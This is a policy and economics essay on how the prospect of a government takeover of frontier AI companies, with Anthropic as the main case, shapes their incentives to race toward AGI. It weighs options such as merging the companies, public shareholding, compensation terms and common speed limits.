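Anthropic has made long-term commitments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which a company should be reluctant to do if it expects to lose its business soon without full payment. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. Mills put all its computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz put them at roughly $800 billion. The totals presumably count different things. At its third-quarter pace of $16.8 billion in revenue, Anthropic would need almost 12 years to take in $800 billion.

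The known total of these promises grew after the June restrictions, but Anthropic may have signed many of the agreements that came to light later before June, so the growth can't show that it ignored the threat. In early June, Augment listed a commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business, the contract with xAI and a reported $36 billion chip lease. In September, AllMind counted more than $180 billion in Anthropic's own announcements. Outsiders had only partial information until October, when the prospectus disclosed the rest.

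Promises of future payment are also weaker evidence than money already spent. If the government took over Anthropic in 2028, the new owner would be responsible for the company's remaining bills, and suppliers would bear the loss if it stopped paying. Current shareholders would lose their shares but wouldn't owe the money. Someone who fears a takeover should therefore be much less willing to pay for a data center today than to sign a contract to rent one later.

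The contracts may also make Anthropic more vulnerable to the government in another way. Mills reported that some require minimum payments regardless of demand, while Anthropic's own customers can cut their usage quickly. If Anthropic failed to meet certain obligations, it could default on others and lose access to the computers it needs. An 18-day ban on its best models did no lasting financial damage, but a year-long ban could set off these defaults and lead to the rescue by nationalization that Schneier and Sanders favor. A company in this position has a strong reason to keep selling and to stay on good terms with officials, whether or not it is close to AGI.

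### The timing of the listing

An early listing fits the idea that owners want to sell their shares before a takeover. Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus on June 1, about three months after the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act. The filing came a day before Trump's executive order and 11 days before the export control directive, so neither could have caused it. In its notice, Anthropic said only that the draft gave it "the option to go public."

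Competition for investors is a simpler explanation. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that analysts thought being first could be decisive, because investors might not want two big AI listings at once. Anthropic and OpenAI could also benefit from listing after SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), because investors would already have seen how new rules on including companies in stock indexes work in practice.

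A listing also protects only the owners who sell, and Anthropic's founders have kept the special share that carries most of the votes. If they had listed mainly because they feared seizure, they would have wanted to sell as much as possible as soon as possible. Large sales by the founders in 2027 would be better evidence of fear than the listing.

Anthropic's plan to go public gave the government more power over it. As Semafor observed during the June standoff, a company can hardly sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion while one of its key products is off the market. Anthropic's staff hurried to Washington that week to negotiate. The company may therefore have made its promises at the end of June as much because of the coming share sale as because of any fear of a takeover.

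### Releases and relations with Washington

David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, predicted that the June directive would have a "chilling effect" on research. He told Roytburg that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model because it could lose billions in revenue to a similar order. Such hesitation would fit the dampening prediction, even though the government hadn't yet acted against OpenAI.

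OpenAI went ahead with its next flagship model, Astra, and Mowshowitz gives the model's quality as one reason for Anthropic's disappointing third quarter. OpenAI may still have delayed Astra, tested it for longer or removed some of its abilities to avoid trouble with the government. If so, the directive made OpenAI more careful but didn't stop it from competing. A faster release wouldn't prove that OpenAI was hurrying because it expected a takeover, since Anthropic had just lost its best product for 18 days and any rival would have seen an opportunity.

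Linthicum also expected Anthropic and the government to make up within 48 hours and quarrel again six weeks later. The standoff lasted longer than he expected, and relations afterward were neither warm nor openly hostile. Anthropic had promised closer cooperation but went on suing over the Pentagon's supply chain label, and it said in its prospectus that it expects to continue the political advocacy that it considers a risk. In September, Trump was still mocking Amodei on social media, calling him a "perfect little angel."

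A company that mainly wanted to lead a national AGI project would probably have been more agreeable. However, Anthropic may gain from some of these conflicts. Semafor noted that most of them have strengthened Anthropic's reputation with the engineers it wants to hire. Because skilled researchers are scarce, refusing the Pentagon could have helped Anthropic compete even though it lost a customer. This effect is missing from both the dampening argument and the hurry argument.

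### Aschenbrenner's own money

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted that The Project would absorb the leading companies, launched a hedge fund around the time he published the forecast. According to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, the fund was managing more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and had gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of that year. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had almost all his net worth in the fund. Its director of research is Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*.

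Aschenbrenner's fund could profit from AI even if the government takes over the industry, as he expects. The fund buys shares in listed companies that make chips, run data centers or generate electricity, and bets against industries that AI could hurt. Its disclosed holdings in mid-2025 included Intel, the chip designer Broadcom and the power company Vistra. Companies like these would receive much of the public money that he expects The Project, the government's AGI program, to spend, so a takeover of OpenAI or Anthropic could even increase their sales.

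His investments are therefore consistent with his forecast, though he gave a different reason for choosing them. He told one investor that AGI would affect the world economy so much that only the most liquid markets would let him take full advantage of it. Chipmakers are also exposed to government intervention, since the government could use the Defense Production Act to make them fill its orders first.

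Early in 2025, the fund disclosed about $459 million in call options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) on Intel. Intel's shares later rose, partly because the government bought a stake in the company. If the fund still held the options then, the man who had predicted a state AGI project profited from the state's investment in a chipmaker.

The example matters for racing because investors who fear a takeover of frontier companies can stay in AI by moving their money to suppliers, which then build more of the chips and power plants that every frontier company needs. In Tullock's contest, investors who expect a smaller prize put their money into an unrelated business, and total spending on the race falls. If they put it into chips instead, the frontier companies may find money harder to raise but computing power cheaper to rent. Aschenbrenner's fund is far too small to have this effect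 alone, and its results up to October 2025 don't show how he responded to the events of 2026.

### Why the effect of the threat is hard to isolate

Anthropic changed so quickly in 2026 that even a strong reaction to the government would be hard to detect. Its quarterly revenue rose from a reported $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $16.8 billion in the third. In May, investors valued the company at about 20 times the annual revenue rate it reported at the time, or about 50 times its first-quarter revenue multiplied by four. On its first trading day, they valued it at about 26 times its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. The multiple therefore rose by about a quarter or fell by about half, depending on which May figure is used.

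Comparing Anthropic with its rivals doesn't isolate investors' fear of government intervention. Anthropic did worse than OpenAI in the third quarter, soon after the government had restricted its models. But customers had also complained about several of its other models, some disliked how long Fable kept their data, and OpenAI had a strong new product. The restrictions also sent business to Anthropic's competitors, so a widening gap could mean that Anthropic lost, that OpenAI gained, or both. If OpenAI's investors concluded that their company might be restricted next, its value would fall too, and the comparison would hide their fear.

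A high share price is also compatible with very different beliefs about a takeover. In each row of this table, the earlier formula for share prices gives a company value of $1.75 trillion.

| Chance of takeover (q) | Fraction of the last price paid (k) | Value without the fear (W) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant | $1.75 trillion |
| 40 percent | 1 | $1.75 trillion |
| 40 percent | 0.8 | $1.98 trillion |
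| 40 percent | 0.25 | $2.63 trillion |

Nobody can observe W, so the price alone doesn't show whether an investor thinks a takeover is impossible, expects full payment if one happens, or fears a heavy loss but has very high hopes for AI. Other doubts also lower the price. Axios noted in June that some investors might discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

Investors may also be calm because they think a takeover is many years away, but even a distant takeover should lower what they will pay today, unless they expect later buyers to be less worried. Anthropic doesn't plan to pay dividends, so its shareholders can get their money back only by selling to someone else. If everyone knew that the government would take the shares in ten years for half their value, buyers in the ninth year would pay about half as much, buyers in the eighth year would anticipate that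 and also pay less, and so on back to the present.

The swings since the listing are another reason not to read too much into the price. Terrats wrote in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that the shares fell below $83 within a week, and Fortune reported that they were about 45 percent above that price by December 4. Investors' estimates of the chance of a takeover can hardly have changed that much in two weeks.

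Even a perfect measure of investors' fears would not capture the motives of the people who decide how fast to work. Anthropic's founders, for example, may care about control of AGI in ways that share prices don't reflect. They could be racing to finish before a takeover that doesn't worry their investors, or they could have lost interest in building AGI because they expect the state to take it, even as investors keep funding the work.

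Better evidence may come now that the shares trade every day. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to reconsider the ruling on the Pentagon's label. The court's answer would change how much pressure the government can apply, but not how many businesses want to use Claude. If Anthropic's shares moved sharply on the day of the answer and Google's didn't, the difference would give a first estimate of how much investors think government pressure costs, although part of it would reflect lost military sales.

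## What could governments do now to change the incentive?

A government can affect the race long before it takes anything over, because companies act on what they expect. Laws and announcements can change the chance of a takeover (q), the share of the prize that owners would get back (c), the value of a role in the state's project (R), and the event that triggers a takeover. Advocates of the options below mostly want to beat China, share wealth or protect private property rather than slow the race, and they often don't discuss what companies would do before a takeover.

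| Option | Chance of takeover (q) | Compensation (c) | Role (R) | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the companies early | Certain | Depends on the merger terms | High for whoever leads the project | The merger date |
| Rule a takeover out | Lower, if companies believe it | Higher if a takeover happens anyway | Little or none | None |
| Announce the terms | May not change | Known in advance | Known in advance | Published |
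| Take a public share | May fall, since the state already owns part | Lower by the share taken | Little change | The date of the transfer |
| Limit speed for all | Could rise or fall | Little change | Little change | Perhaps a breach of the limit |

### Merging the companies early

Companies in the same project don't compete with one another for a commercial prize. In Gan's model, three racing companies accept a month's delay only if it removes at least about 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard. The same formula gives a threshold of 0.25 points for a single developer, which has no rival and bears all the danger it creates.

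Forethought also expects a merger to reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could restrain separate companies too, and competition sometimes improves safety. Rivals have a reason to examine one another's systems, and a company may publish safety research to look more responsible than its competitors.

The larger objection is that the race would shift from companies to countries. Combining the West's chips could give the United States a bigger lead over China, which would let it slow down later. But China might merge its own companies in response, or try to hold the American project back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it would also have a harder time defending a pause at the critical moment. Forethought thinks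 the net effect is unclear, though its best guess is that the race with China would intensify.

Gan's formula can give a rough estimate of how much a merger would help, although the model covers only companies in one country. Suppose a Chinese project is a fourth competitor, equal to the three American companies. Merging the three would leave two competitors, lowering the hurdle from 10.6 to 5 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 81 to 53 percent, still far higher than with a single developer. If states also thought a month's lead was twice as decisive as companies do, the hurdle after the merger would be 9.5 percent, and most of the improvement would disappear.

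Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race between two countries directly. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost, D, for the added danger. Each country then prefers to accelerate, whatever the other does, when:

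**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > D**

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the left side is 16. With D at 10, each country can expect 60 if both keep to the normal pace and 50 if both accelerate. But a country that accelerates alone can expect 66, so both accelerate and end up worse off. With D at 20, accelerating alone yields 56, which is less than 60, so the two countries could keep to the normal pace. Even then, each would want to accelerate if it expected the other to, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress ways for countries to check on each other.

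A merger doesn't change any of these numbers by itself. In the model, countries decide the pace, but at present companies mostly do, and a merger could help by giving that decision to the government. A government that ran the only American project could propose a slower pace to China without first having to bind several private companies, though it could also use the same control to accelerate.

Abraham and colleagues list Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) among several analyses of when cooperation between countries would be stable. The remedies in this work include an international consortium modeled on Cold War arms control, with real-time access to advanced models and penalties for cheating. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a joint project between governments, which would address the problem more directly, but Forethought doesn't plan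 to continue most of that work.

A merger announced in advance would slow the race from the day of the announcement only if the companies expected equal roles in the merged project. If the government announced the merger two years ahead and let the leading company run the project, the companies would have two years to fight for the lead.

Forethought worries more about power than speed. A single project would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct, and the public might get less access to advanced AI because nobody would be competing to sell it. The government could let other companies sell access to the project's models, or bar the project from lobbying. But officials could later drop such rules, whereas separate companies restrain one another as long as they compete. Forethought therefore leans against a merger, but says nobody should be confident either way.

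### Full public ownership

Some advocates of nationalization want state ownership because they distrust the companies' motives, not because they want to win a race. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that publicly owned models could serve democratic values instead of corporate profit, and point to the government's long record of fostering technology, from space to telecommunications.

A plan to take over AGI companies only if investors lost faith in them shouldn't slow a successful leader. It could even encourage reckless spending if owners expected the state to rescue them on good terms. But if the state fully owned every leading company, it would gain nothing when one beat another, and it could order all of them to slow down.

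Whether a public owner would be cautious depends on who controls the state. Meyerson (2026) recalls the socialist Michael Harrington's saying that any idiot can nationalize a company, but the question is whether he can socialize it. Meyerson applies this to President Trump, whose interest in owning companies he attributes to a need to control things. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is a tool for cheapening labor and that a change of owner would not alter this. Neither argument shows that public ownership would speed up the race, but both are reasons to doubt that a public owner would automatically be cautious.

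### Ruling a takeover out

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more private companies build AGI and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. The host government would promise not to nationalize the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom thinks the existing system is already fairly close to this model, so the proposal is partly a case for keeping that system as it is.

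Bostrom's fairness argument is that the United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's population, and a national project would exclude everyone else from ownership. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he estimates about 0.96 for an American project owned equally by all Americans. Global stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. That is still extremely unequal, as he acknowledges, and people in poor countries would have very little say. He also argues that rival countries would have less reason to race or commit sabotage if they owned part of the leading company, though he expects the effect today to be small.

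R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, makes a free-market case against nationalization and government shareholdings. Thierer argues that competition reveals which ideas work, and that a government with a stake in AI would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

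The competition Thierer values also drives the race. If governments made a believable promise not to take over AGI projects, companies would expect to gain more from building AGI, but they would no longer have a reason to finish before the state acts. The promise could therefore increase racing among companies that fear losing AGI after they build it, and reduce it among those that fear losing their chance to build it.

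Bostrom's model still permits some kinds of takeover. The American government could block a release, vet technical staff or halt development until a company met safety standards, so the June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models might have been allowed. The model would make owners safer but give much less protection to founders who care about control.

Wide share ownership could weaken the race in another way. Bostrom notes that investors can protect themselves by buying shares in all the likely winners. An investor with equal stakes in every company has no financial reason to care which one wins and would lose everything in a catastrophe, so such investors should want all the companies to slow down together. They can act on this only if their shares carry enough votes, but Bostrom points out that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Meta and in Alphabet, Google's owner.

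Bostrom is neutral on whether there should be one company or several. If there were one, the government could subsidize it, restrict its competitors' access to chips or force them to merge with it. This would eventually end the contest, but until the government chose, companies would have a strong reason to compete to be the one chosen.

### Announcing the trigger and the terms

A government that won't rule out a takeover could at least say when it would act and what it would pay, which companies now have to guess. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework that supports his June order on reviewing new models. The letter objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Publishing the framework would show companies which abilities worry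 the government, but it wouldn't tell them when to expect a takeover, because the framework covers a voluntary review.

A clearly defined trigger for takeover can still create bad incentives. A fixed date can make companies speed up to finish before it, and a capability test can lead them to stop just below the threshold or hide what their systems can do. Of the triggers compared earlier, a takeover two years after a company reached AGI was the least harmful, because a company that finished sooner would just be taken over sooner. A government might also promise to take over only after misconduct, such as hiding a model from inspectors. Honest companies would then have less reason to fear a takeover, however fast they worked, but they would need to trust the government's definition of misconduct.

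Governments can also design the payment to reduce racing. In the running example, three companies compete for a prize of $900 billion, each has another $300 billion that it keeps if it loses, and there is a 40 percent chance of a takeover. If the state takes over all three and pays each its full value, the winner receives $1,200 billion and each loser $300 billion, so winning is still worth $900 billion more than losing. If the state instead promises to split the same total equally, each company receives $600 billion. Winning then brings no gain if a takeover follows, and the expected gap between winning and losing falls to $540 billion. As a result, each company spends $120 billion in Tullock's contest instead of $200 billion, and Gan's hurdle falls from 8.25 to 5.25 percent.

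The owners as a group would lose nothing under this plan, so investors would have little reason to leave the industry. But the winner would receive half of what its company was worth, which a court would probably find inadequate, so the companies would have to agree to the plan in advance. While they are level, each can expect $600 billion under either arrangement, so signing costs them nothing on average. Once one company has pulled ahead, it has a strong reason to refuse, because it would expect to receive less by signing. A government that wants an agreement like this should therefore seek it before any company pulls ahead.

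### Taking a share of the profits

Public shareholding has the most political support of any option in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump said on June 5 that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and described the idea as making the public "a partnership in this revolution." Sam Altman had privately suggested a government stake to officials well before that, and in April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. Sanders notes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that Anthropic has also proposed national funds with stakes in AI.

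Senator Sanders introduced his own bill on June 18. Its 50 percent stock tax would create a fund worth about $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5 percent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions they thought harmed the public. According to The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*, the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, which should include all the frontier companies.

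The tax would halve both what owners could win and what they could lose in a catastrophe, so it would leave Gan's hurdle unchanged. It would therefore raise public revenue without discouraging development, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a slower race. However, investors might be less willing to fund a company that still had to raise money for a data center.

A tax on exceptional gains would slow the race more. In the running example, the three companies and the prize are together worth $1,800 billion, and the table compares three ways of taxing them. The "excess" is the part of a company's value above $300 billion.

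| Tax | Public share if no catastrophe ($ billion) | Racing hurdle | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of everything | 900 | 8.25% | 75% |
| Half of the excess | 450 | 5.75% | 53% to 66% |
| Two-thirds of the excess | 600 | 4.5% | 49% |

The public share is worth nothing after a catastrophe, so taking half of everything is worth $225 billion on average (a quarter of $900 billion). Taking two-thirds of the excess is worth about $308 billion, before allowing for an extra year of waiting. These figures extend Gan's model and use its high estimate of the danger. With a lower estimate, taking half of everything could easily raise more.

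The votes attached to the shares may matter more than the money. A fund that owned half of every company would gain nothing from one company beating another. If it could make all three companies adopt the pace that Gan calculates is best for them jointly, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent and the expected value of the fund's $900 billion share would rise from $225 billion to about $850 billion. Even after allowing for a wait of more than four extra years, the share would be worth over three times as much. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and the commission could use its votes to do this, whereas the tax alone would not.

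One part of the bill could work against him. It would require large companies with both AI and other businesses to separate the two, so that the public gets its stake in the AI business. Google's AI business might then have no profitable search business to protect, so its managers would have less to lose in a catastrophe. Google's shareholders would still own part of both businesses, so the effect depends on whose interests the managers serve.

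In July, Michael Bloomberg argued against Trump's idea, saying that shareholding would turn the government from a regulator into a profit-seeking investor and lead to "cronyism" (Fortune, 2026). His argument is most convincing if the government has a stake in only one company. If it owned part of OpenAI alone, it would profit when OpenAI beat Anthropic, and it could help OpenAI win by giving it contracts or restricting Anthropic. Equal stakes in each company would remove that reason to favor one, but a government that relied on AI dividends before an election might still resist slowing AI development.

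In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, Schneier and his co-author agree with Sanders that concentrated power and wealth are the most urgent danger from AI, but they reject his proposed fund, which would hold half the stock.

### Limiting speed for every company

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It followed a series of alarming safety failures at AI companies. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start."

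Under the accord, each company is supposed to set up four layers of control: monitoring of its models for dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment, an internal team that makes sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor that evaluates the company, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord has no penalties or rules about the pace of development, though it mentions that laws might follow.

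Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster. It could make the race safer by increasing safety work, but companies would offset some of that benefit by doing more research. If every company raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies would also raise the share for research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. If the companies also had to follow a common limit on research, it would fall to about 4 percent.

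A promise by one company to slow down would achieve much less than a rule for all of them. If one of the three cut its research to the level that would be best for the group, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall by 18 percentage points, to 57 percent, while a common rule would reduce it by about four times as much. This supports Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone, though the smaller reduction is still not trivial.

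No government seems likely to accept Gan's ideal rule, which would delay AGI by more than four years. A limit that delayed AGI by at most a year would let companies use 7.7 percent of their computing power for research and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent, a bigger reduction than the large increase in safety work would achieve.

These results depend on companies learning how to make AI safer while they wait. In Gan's model, a delay without that learning only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, and nobody should accept it. Governments would also have to enforce any rule on companies that could gain a lead by secretly breaking it, and the rule wouldn't bind foreign competitors. Even an agreement to meet and set safety standards, as in the accord, may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among competitors to slow their research would raise larger ones unless the government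 authorized it.

A common rule could lower q or raise it. If it made AI development safer and more predictable, the government would have less reason to take over. But officials would need to know how each company used its chips, and perhaps to approve large training runs, which would make a later takeover easier. Requiring state approval for every frontier training run would arguably be a takeover in itself. Founders who want control might dislike that almost as much as a merger, even though they would keep their companies.

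### Promises that are hardest to keep when they matter most

Most of these options depend on the government promising not to seize a company, or to pay in full, or to take no more than half. The government may sincerely want companies to believe the promise now and still have good reasons to break it later, which economists call a commitment problem. Those reasons get stronger as the technology becomes more powerful. The promise is easy to keep if AGI turns out to be a modest commercial product. But if AGI becomes decisive in war or makes one company richer than most countries, the promise is worth far more to the owners, and the government gives up far more by keeping it.

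Suppose AGI is equally likely to be worth $200 billion or $1,600 billion, an average of $900 billion. The government promises not to take it, but breaks the promise if it is worth $1,600 billion and pays the company a quarter of that value. The company's expected prize is then $300 billion. If the government were just as likely to break its promise, but did so regardless of AGI's value, the expected prize would be about $563 billion. A company can therefore believe that the government will probably keep its word and still expect to lose most of the prize.

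Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be more vulnerable to a government takeover than defense contractors, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across important political districts. An AGI company would employ few people relative to its value, and the public might blame it for large job losses. The government could also cite national security to justify a takeover.

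American policy in 2026 gives companies little reason to rely on informal assurances. On June 2, Trump signed an order that made early government access to models voluntary. Three days later he spoke of taking stakes in the companies, and a week after that the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. By late September, he was praising the industry for policing itself. One president's promise also doesn't bind the next. Sacks has warned conservatives that a future Democratic administration could use against them the powers they are now considering (The Next Web, 2026).

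A law that expressly barred the seizure of AI companies would be a stronger commitment than a speech, because a president who acted alone would have a weaker case in court. But a later Congress could repeal the law, and would be most likely to do so in an emergency. A promise to compensate companies for a takeover is more believable than a promise not to take them over, because the Constitution already requires payment and Congress can't repeal that requirement by ordinary law. The courts can still set a low price, and they may take years to do it.

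Foreign investors could give the United States more reason to keep its promises. In Bostrom's model, other countries might each own up to 20 percent of an AGI company, and treaties could protect their shares. Some data centers and model weights would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States took over the company. Bostrom also considers giving foreign governments the power to switch off American data centers. For example, if nine countries held keys, the data centers might run only while at least four kept sending approval, so any six could shut them down by withholding it.

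These arrangements would be hard to combine with American security policy. The government restricted Anthropic's models in June to keep foreigners from using them, and it would not want copies of the weights in other countries. A company that began moving its best technology abroad might provoke the takeover it feared, because officials would want to act before the technology left the country.

Bostrom also hopes that wealthy and politically influential Americans would defend companies they had invested in. They probably would, but they might also resist safety rules or taxes that most voters wanted. A promise that no future government can break would prevent voters from later changing policy on the most powerful technology in the country. Protecting the owners' money is easier to justify than protecting their control, because a legislature could guarantee fair payment and still keep the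 power to stop a dangerous model.

Government shareholding may be a partial answer, because a government that already owns half of a company gains less by seizing the rest. Suppose a seizure would cost the government $400 billion in lawsuits, lost staff and damaged trust. The government would gain by seizing all of a company worth $700 billion, but if it already owned half, the remaining $350 billion wouldn't cover the cost. It would still gain by seizing the other half of a company worth $1.2 trillion, so shareholding wouldn't protect the most valuable companies.

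Governments that take over AGI projects have their own commitment problem. They may promise to keep a merged project under democratic control, sell its services widely and return civilian rights to the companies after the emergency. Forethought asks what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. A company deciding whether to join also has to ask what would stop the government from taking away the role it has offered.
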